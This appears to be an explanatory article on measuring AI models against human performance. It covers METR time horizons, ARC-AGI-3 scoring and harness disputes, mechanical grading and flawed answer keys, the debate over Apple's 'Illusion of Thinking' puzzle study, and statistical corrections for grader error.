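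People often failed the long tasks too, which raises the question of what success rate a model should have to match. METR plays down the human success rates because the contractors had weak incentives to finish. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these imperfect rates are still a better standard than a fixed 50%. That seems right for claims about matching people, as long as readers know how the incentives worked. A fixed 50% is better for comparing models over time.

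The larger problem is that tasks have become too long to time. METR (2026) reported in January that its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. By May, it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

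METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work like this, experts' judgment of the result matters more than how long a person takes.

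### Thirty people and one model

The puzzle-writer needs nothing so expensive. Suppose she gives her 20 puzzles to 30 adults under the same conditions as the model. They average 14 right with a standard deviation of 3, while the model gets 17. She can estimate the model's percentile in three steps:

1. The model is (17 − 14) ÷ 3 = 1 standard deviation above the human average.
2. On a bell curve, 84% of people fall below that point, so the model is at about the 84th percentile. Because scores are whole numbers, this is a compromise between the 80% of people who would score below 17 and the 88% who would score 17 or less.
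3. With only 30 people, the average and the standard deviation are uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from the 71st to the 93rd percentile.

The percentile describes how the model did on these 20 puzzles, but it doesn't show that the model is better than the average person at puzzles of this kind. The Wilson interval for 17 out of 20 runs from 64% to 95%, which includes the human average of 70% (14 puzzles). A model that solved 70% of such puzzles in the long run would still get 17 or more out of 20 right about 11% of the time.

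That interval ignores which puzzles the 30 people found hard. A more precise method compares the model with people on each puzzle separately. Suppose 26 of the 30 people solved each of 15 easy puzzles, and six solved each of the other five. The average score is still 14. For each puzzle, the tester subtracts the proportion of people who solved it from the model's result (1 or 0). If the model solves an easy puzzle, the difference is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. If it fails a hard one, the difference is 0 − 0.20 = −0.20.

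The average difference is 0.15, or 15 percentage points, no matter which three puzzles the model missed. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 differences divided by √20. Multiplying it by 2.09, the t value for 20 items, gives a rough 95% margin of error.

| | Misses three hard puzzles | Misses three easy puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average lead | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.25 | 0.52 |
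| 95% interval for the lead | 3 to 27 points | −10 to 40 points |

If the model's three misses were on hard puzzles, she has reasonable evidence that it beats the average person on puzzles like these. Allowing for chance differences among the 30 people widens the interval only slightly, to about 2 to 28 points. If the three misses were on easy puzzles, the evidence is much weaker, because another 20 puzzles with a different mix could easily reverse the result. Both calculations assume the puzzles come from separate scenarios. Running the model several times on each puzzle and using its success rate, instead of scoring one run as 1 or 0, would make the comparison more precise.

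### Equal scores with different causes

The two columns also show different kinds of solver, even though their totals are the same. A model that misses the puzzles most people miss may find them hard for similar reasons, but one that solves the hardest puzzles and fails the easiest is probably doing something else.

The riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered are a real example. Models did much better on the originals, and people did much better on the versions with the trick removed. A test with equal numbers of each would have given the models 68% and people 66%. A reader who saw only those totals would have concluded that models and people were about equally good at riddles, and missed that they did well on different kinds.

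A high score can also come from a shortcut that people would not use. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully classified skin cancers from photographs but relied partly on whether there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. Removing the rulers would have revealed this shortcut, which could not be detected by comparing the system's total score with doctors' scores.

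In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task that separates two causes of failure. A player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Some buttons are temporarily blocked, so the player can't keep pressing the same one. Even perfect play wins only 67.8% of games, because the evidence is sometimes misleading.

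Of the 50 people recruited, 46 completed 100 games each, and they won about 61%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence it had gathered. The difference between that figure and the player's real score measures how much poor conclusions lowered the score. The rest of the shortfall from 67.8% comes from poor choices of which button to press. Several models with extended reasoning matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, significantly so in all but one of the setups tested.

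People and models received matching instructions but worked under different conditions. People used a graphical version that prevented them from pressing blocked buttons, while models used text and sometimes chose a blocked button. When the researchers excluded games with such errors, extended reasoning still helped models more with drawing conclusions than with choosing buttons. The difference in time could matter more, because people played in a one-hour competition that allowed about 36 seconds per game, while models could write thousands of tokens of reasoning. People might have drawn better conclusions without the time limit, so the models' strength in drawing conclusions is less certain than their weakness in choosing buttons.

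## A worked case: people and models on ARC-AGI-3

Unequal conditions for people and models also affect the results of ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or more. The models had improved, but the test's makers had also changed the human reference score and the conditions models played under.

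### 135 games and no instructions

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes ARC-AGI-3, built 135 games for it. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 are reserved for its competition. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In a public game called BP35, for example, clicking on a green support removes it, and when gravity points upwards the player rises into any clear cell above. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 354 such mechanisms in the public games.

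To get human scores, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, without mentioning AI. Participants received a fee plus $5 for each game they finished. They could play each game only once, because the test is meant to measure learning and a repeat player has already done some of it. ARC Prize also had online data from a preview of the test but did not use it for scoring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that some of the online players might have tried the games anonymously before logging in.

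ARC Prize has published three different descriptions of the study. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, accompanied the launch in March 2026, but the figures below are from a later version dated 20 April. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released the data for the public games in April, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* came out in September.

| | April account | Technical report | September post |
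|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 458 | 486 | About 500 |
| Fee | About $130 | $115–140 | $115 |
| People per game | Around ten | Exactly ten | Not given |

None of them explains the differences. The technical report says that ARC Prize excluded a few people who rushed through games to collect bonuses, which might account for the 28 missing participants, but it doesn't say how many. A difference that small would hardly affect the results. The number of people per game matters more, and it wasn't "exactly ten". The released data show between 10 and 54 plays for each public game. Across all 414 candidate games, the report's 2,893 attempts average only seven per game.

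### Scoring one level

The score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level that a model completes, it compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a human reference number, h:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120 actions. The reference is the median of those who finished, which is 50. A model that takes 100 actions scores (50 ÷ 100)², or 25%. One that takes 40 would score 156% without the cap, so it gets 115%. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both say 115%.)

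Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The overall score is the average across games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for reasoning between moves, however long it takes.

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the reference number of actions on a level. It calls the effect negligible because a solution that slow would score under 4% on that level. This is true for the level itself, but a model has to complete the levels in order, so stopping it also rules out any points from later levels, which carry more weight. People instead had a time limit, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a hard stop at 30.

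### What "human level" has meant

As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. In the data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished.

Many of the others might have finished if they had kept trying. Across the whole study, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit, which suggests that people often gave up. The $5 bonus gave them the same reason to skip hard games as in the ARC-AGI-2 tests. The 42% therefore probably understates what people could do.

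A score of 100% means something different for a model, and that meaning has changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the reference for each level was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, and that beating it earned no extra credit. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the score cap from 100% to 115%. It had found a level where one unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, so using a very fast player as the reference partly rewarded luck.

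In the worked example, this change moves the reference from 40 actions to 50 and raises the score of the model that took 100 actions from 16% to 25%. It makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, because the rule still picks the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level, which carries the most weight. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point.

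Neither reference represents the average person who took the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the released logs that the average tester scored 48%. The worked example shows how the average can be that low when the human reference is 100%. Under the current rule, the two fastest players would score 115% each on that level, the third 100%, and the other two finishers 51% and 17%. The five who didn't finish would score 0%, so the average for all ten would be 40%. A model that scored 100% on that level would match the third-best of the ten players.

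OpenAI would benefit from a low human average, but the logs are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The estimate also seems reasonable given that people finished 42% of plays and earned partial credit in many others.

In *momom2's shortform*, momom2, a harsher critic, called the claim that people solve everything and AI almost nothing "basically p-hacking". It is fair to complain that the reference leaves out everyone who failed. But "p-hacking" implies that ARC Prize chose its rules to make models look bad, and the April change made those rules slightly more lenient towards models. Nor could any choice of human reference have turned scores below 1% into good ones, because those models were completing very few levels.

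### Playing without a memory

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the analysis found three error patterns that explained the low scores. OpenAI said this work prompted it to look more closely at its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that much of that model's confusion came from the harness.

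ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 past screens. People in Liu and colleagues' study who finished a public game took about 950 actions on average.

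OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarized long histories, which it calls compaction, instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the same model played the same games in both conditions, so easy games or prior exposure to them would not readily explain the gap. Even with the new settings, the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

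The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness. The 38.3% isn't comparable with either score because it comes from the public games and they come from the semi-private ones.

In September, ARC Prize itself tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. It used both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" with OpenAI's memory features.

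| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The figures most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest of the six scores in each column. Picking the highest makes little difference for the adapter, where the lowest score is 96.7%, but a large difference for the standard harness. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

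Oddly, the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness carries forward. ARC Prize doesn't say whether this happened. If it did, it would be further evidence that the standard harness mainly tested how well the model kept notes.

The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and admitted that her own outlet had printed the comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. That is still a very large improvement between two models released about two months apart, so her headline understates the model's contribution.

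With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The reference is the median of those who completed a level, so a typical finisher would beat it on just under half of the levels. Astra therefore used far fewer actions than the people who succeeded, who were already a better-than-average group.

### A common interface or normal product settings

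ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so differences in score reflect the models and not the engineering around them. It also believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

It had good reason to distrust custom software. Before launch, it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University. On a variant of one public game, the model scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On BP35, the model scored 0% either way. When people who have studied some of the games build a harness, a model's score with it partly measures how clever those people were.

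But that evidence doesn't count against the settings OpenAI changed, because nobody designed them for these games. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and both settings are part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company argues that a test without them doesn't reflect the model people use.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In his reply, quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered that acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for both harnesses, with results labelled and reported separately.

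A common interface can also favor one model over another. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the same procedure put OpenAI's model at a greater disadvantage than Claude.

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable at 97.72% with an adapter, behind GPT-6.2. A buyer who plans to use a model with its normal memory settings should give more weight to the adapter scores, but when both scores are this close to 100%, a two-point gap from single runs is a poor basis for choosing.

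### What people were allowed

The provider adapter comes closer than the original harness to the memory conditions people had. A person who discovers that clicking removes a green support still knows this on the next move and remembers the plan behind the click. The human equivalent of the original harness would be a relay in which a new person makes each move after reading the previous players' notes. ARC Prize said in April that people and AI had received identical information. That may be true of the instructions, but only people kept their thoughts from one move to the next.

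The adapter doesn't exactly match the human test conditions either. People had no scratch pad, whereas a model's saved reasoning works much like one. People saw coloured pictures, while the model in OpenAI's test received each screen as text. People also had to finish within half an hour, but a model had no equivalent limit on thinking time.

Letting the model run code makes its test conditions even less like the people's. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize warned that those results came from the model and its tools together, whereas the people had no such help.

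The adapter is therefore the fairer condition for testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The standard harness has a narrower use, comparing how well different models cope when they have to keep their own notes. A low score on it is weak evidence that a model learns worse than people do.

### How far the result reaches

ARC Prize ran the Astra tests on games that the public can't see, so OpenAI could not have picked the games or discarded bad runs. Together with the scores at all six effort levels, this is strong evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind in fewer moves than the people who finish them, as long as it keeps its memory. The gap in scores between the two harnesses is far too large to be chance. Saved reasoning and compaction changed together, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

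Efficiency can be measured in money as well as moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Models may also learn the games differently from people. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games and compared their successful runs with those of models in three harnesses. Half of the human runs included a rough description of a rule, such as an enemy following the player, compared with 14.3% of the models' runs. The models' records also contained precise descriptions, including one that listed an enemy's route as five coordinates. Part of this difference could come from comparing speech with written records, and the dataset includes no failed human runs. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that a model with a human-level score has learned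 the games as people do.

The scores also do not measure how well a model would learn something less structured than a game. ARC Prize says the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

The most important missing figure is the average person's score on the semi-private games. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% come from those games, but the released human data and OpenAI's estimate of 48% cover only the public ones. ARC Prize's technical report says the semi-private games are harder, while its testing policy says the public games are. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the technical report better, but one model's scores don't establish how hard the games are for people. ARC Prize could largely resolve this without revealing the games by publishing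 the average human score on the semi-private set, along with how many people tried and finished each game.

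## Grading answers by a fixed rule

In mechanical grading, a fixed rule or program scores every answer, so nobody has to judge individual cases. In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, for example, the game's software determines whether a model has finished a level. Mechanical grading would stop the puzzle-writer from accepting half-right answers, and anyone who has the model's replies can repeat it. But if the rule is bad, the program still applies it to every answer. In a well-known 2025 dispute, a grading program marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

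### From a reply to a score

The program first has to find the answer in the reply. If a model responds to the bridge puzzle with "The answer is 17 minutes, which beats the obvious 19," a program that takes the last number would extract 19 and mark a right answer wrong. The tester can avoid this by asking for the answer on a separate final line, such as "ANSWER: 17", and having the program read only that line.

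The next step is to normalise the answer, which means removing differences that don't matter. For example, "17", "17.0", "17 min" and "seventeen minutes" should all become 17. These rules determine what counts as the same answer, so a careless one can let mistakes through. A rule that deletes all units, for instance, would also accept "17 hours". The tester should settle the rules on trial replies, before the runs she reports. After normalising the answer, the program compares it with the answer key or checks whether it meets the puzzle's conditions.

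Some replies contain no answer to compare. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 60 are right, 20 are wrong, 12 stop at the output limit, 5 are refusals and 3 are blank or unreadable. It got 60% of all replies right, or 75% of the 80 that contain an answer. A hospital that needs a schedule every time should use the first figure. Someone who wants to know whether the model can solve the puzzles should raise the output limit and run them again, because a cut-off reply doesn't show what the model would have answered. The tester should report all five counts, whichever figure she chooses as her main result.

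### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on what the model has to produce.

| Rule | Suitable for | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Multiple choice, names, whole numbers | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Numeric tolerance | Measurements and estimates | Accepts a near miss when only the exact number is right |
| Unit tests | Computer programs | Pass a program that fails on inputs nobody tried |
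| Simulator | Sequences of moves, schedules | Enforces different rules from those in the prompt |
| Proof checker | Formal proofs | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement |

A tolerance has to suit the quantity. A 1% tolerance is reasonable for the weight of a bridge, but if the answer is the year 1969, it accepts any year from 1950 to 1988.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with known answers. Suppose a model writes a program for the bridge puzzle that always sends the two slowest walkers across together. It passes a test with times of 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes and another with 2, 3, 7 and 11. It fails with 1, 4, 5 and 10, where having the fastest walker escort the others one by one is quicker. A tester who used only the first two cases would have passed a faulty program.

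Rules that look only at the final answer also accept right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) had models write proofs in a very simple logical language, which a program could then check. On one of its tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems graded by final answer, the same three models were within four points of one another. The two tests also differ in content and difficulty, so the grading method explains only part of the contrast.

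One proof checker tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first real error in a proof. This distinguishes bad reasoning from untidy writing, which a simple pass or fail grade would not do. Its results showed that leading models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in the individual steps.

None of these rules works well for answers such as essays or advice, so testers often use a language model to grade them instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they set out to measure. With any grading method, the system being tested must not have access to the answer key or the grader.

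### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, the language Anthropic used for its invariant subspace proof, a small core program tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from those axioms. Readers should still check that the proof doesn't add axioms or use "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unproved step with a warning.

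Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim "a − b is never negative" is false for ordinary subtraction but easy to prove in Lean if a and b are natural numbers. A model could prove this correctly without addressing the original question. A formal statement may also contain an assumption that nothing can satisfy, in which case any conclusion follows.

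Someone who understands the question therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The outside auditors did this when they confirmed that the statement Claude had proved was about Hilbert spaces.

### Wrong answers in the key

A grader can work perfectly and still give a wrong score if the answer key is wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. Its report, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, estimated that published research directly contradicted the key on 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer in the key was oganesson, but physicists have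 made only a few atoms of it, and it is probably not a gas.

The exam's makers later reported a lower rate of expert disagreement, about 18%, for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Even at that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82% on the subset. A much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the answer key or shared the errors in it.

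The makers' selection method probably made this worse. They kept questions on which leading models were marked wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Anyone who collects hard questions this way should check the keys with particular care.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

A test item with no solution is worse than one with a wrong answer key, because no answer can earn the mark. Unsolvable items became part of a public argument after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles reached a certain size. The paper, by six Apple researchers, drew wide press coverage as evidence that these models don't really reason.

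They used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there
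- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move. A program searched each reply for a list of moves, removed comments and tidied the format. A simulator then carried out the moves one by one and checked that each was legal and that the last one reached the goal. Any valid solution passed, even if it wasn't the shortest, but one illegal move made an answer fail. The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model and analysed only replies that followed the requested format.

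One version of the prompt for Checker Jumping asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted longer ones. Another version dropped the word "minimum". A model that followed the first version would have been solving a harder problem than the one the simulator graded.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, eventually to zero or nearly zero on all four. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned longer as puzzles became harder, but began to reason less near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

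### Puzzles that nobody can solve

The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. The researchers used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for larger groups. With three seats, no more than five pairs can cross. Opus and Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test included groups of six or more pairs and counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure.

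This objection is correct, and the scores for those groups don't measure the models' ability. A short program could have prevented the problem. Six pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 8,192 ways, so a computer can try every possible sequence almost instantly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) used this kind of exhaustive search to find a shortest solution for each of its 10,817 puzzles, which came from the same four families. The small models it trained scored 0% on River Crossing, which was a real failure because every puzzle had a solution.

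Opus and Lawsen went further and said that models had lost marks "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they quoted no replies in which a model had done so. The impossible groups also don't explain the failures on smaller ones. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves with a two-seat boat, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that puzzle, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

### Did the models run out of room?

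The second objection was that a full solution to Tower of Hanoi was too long for the models to write. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Opus and Lawsen assumed about five tokens per move and said the format required the models to repeat the whole list at every step, so they squared the number of moves. But the prompt asked for a complete list with each proposed solution, not after each move. The table compares the two calculations.

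| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens by the squared formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 315 | 19,845 |
| 7 | 127 | 635 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 84 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 5.4 billion |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens. By the squared formula, they could not have solved a puzzle with more than six disks. (Opus and Lawsen give the maximum as seven or eight, which doesn't follow from their equation.) Yet DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts.

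The objection applies to the largest puzzles. At five tokens per move, a list of moves for 14 or more disks would exceed the token limit even if the model spent no tokens on reasoning. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They also showed that the models usually made mistakes long before they reached the limit. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves.

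Opus and Lawsen's rebuttal lists Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, as its first author. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Its reference to the Apple paper carries the number of a different paper, about DeepSeek-R1. Readers still took the rebuttal seriously. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a later study of Tower of Hanoi, repeated the claim that the format required the full list of moves at every step.

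### What the simulator could not see

Reading the replies gave a better explanation for some failures. Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran part of the Tower of Hanoi test. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the full solution would take too many tokens and gave the correct algorithm. It then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through them. This could explain why the models reasoned less on larger puzzles. The simulator recorded only an illegal move, so its results didn't show whether a model had tried and made a mistake or had given up.

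Chan's finding doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full solution takes only 255 moves, and it doesn't settle what the test measured. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They reported "very high accuracy" but gave no figures and admitted that they had run too few trials. Writing a program for a famous puzzle shows that a model knows the method, whereas the Apple test measured whether the model could carry out the method by hand for hundreds of moves. Models failed at this even when the prompt supplied the algorithm. Chan argues that a person would write a program too, so failing to do it by hand is poor evidence of an inability to reason. That seems right, but the failure still matters for work that requires a model to follow a long procedure without tools.

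The sudden collapse is also weak evidence, because a small, constant error rate can produce a steep fall. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. But they also give a formula that undermines this argument. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing a puzzle of L moves is about p to the power L. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver with p at 99.9% would complete 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles.

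However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. One would expect this if it gave up on the larger puzzle, as Chan observed.

### Later tests of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each reply short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is further evidence that output length was not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

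The researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no searching, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back without separating any actor from their own agent. Gemini could therefore write a long, correct list of crossings when the pattern was simple, but this doesn't show that the original models would have solved the harder puzzles if the impossible ones had been left out.

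Systems built around language models have gone further on Tower of Hanoi. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate each problem into a formal description, which a planning program then solved. This worked on hard Hanoi problems of a kind that models struggle with on their own. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. The system used separate model calls for each move and chose the result by vote. The whole system achieved this result, but it shows that a long task can be completed even when single steps are unreliable.

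Utsho and colleagues still found steep drops on nine kinds of puzzle when they tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Much stronger models have appeared since.

The Apple team was right in its central observation that the models of early 2025 failed at long puzzles well within their output limits. Its broader conclusion about fundamental barriers does not follow, because some of the puzzles were impossible, some solutions were too long to write, and the grading program did not distinguish giving up from making a mistake.

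### Checking the grader by hand

The Network recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Testers need to check both passes and failures, because checking only failures will reveal right answers that the grader rejected but miss wrong answers that it accepted.

Suppose a program grades 1,000 answers and passes 700 of them. The tester draws 60 passes and 60 failures at random, mixes them together and hides the program's decisions. She or a colleague then works out each problem before looking at the key, so that the check can also catch errors in the key. Suppose 59 of the 60 passes turn out to be right, as do 15 of the 60 failures. The corrected score is

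0.70 × 59/60 + 0.30 × 15/60 = 0.763, or about 76%.

Because the samples are small, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. It is still a clear improvement on the program's 70%.

The tester can also use the 15 wrongly rejected answers to improve the grading. If most of them give times as "0:17" instead of "17", she can add a rule for that form, regrade all 1,000 answers and check a new sample. If she is comparing several models, she has to regrade every model's answers with the new rule.

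### Correcting a score for grader error

Sometimes the tester already knows how often a grader makes mistakes, for example because she has tried it on a set of answers that experts had marked. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and the observed score is 70%. If t is the true share of right answers, the observed score has two parts, the right answers that the grader accepted and the wrong answers that it let through:

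0.70 = 0.90 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 ÷ 0.85 = 0.765, or about 76%.

We can check this with 100 answers, of which 76 are right and 24 are wrong. On average, the grader accepts 68.4 of the right ones and 1.2 of the wrong ones, for a total of 69.6, or about 70.

The corrected score depends heavily on the assumed error rates. It would be 72% if the grader accepted 95% of right answers, and 81% if it accepted 85%. Very low scores need particular caution because a grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers would give a model about 5% even if every answer was wrong. A reported score of 4% may therefore include no right answers.

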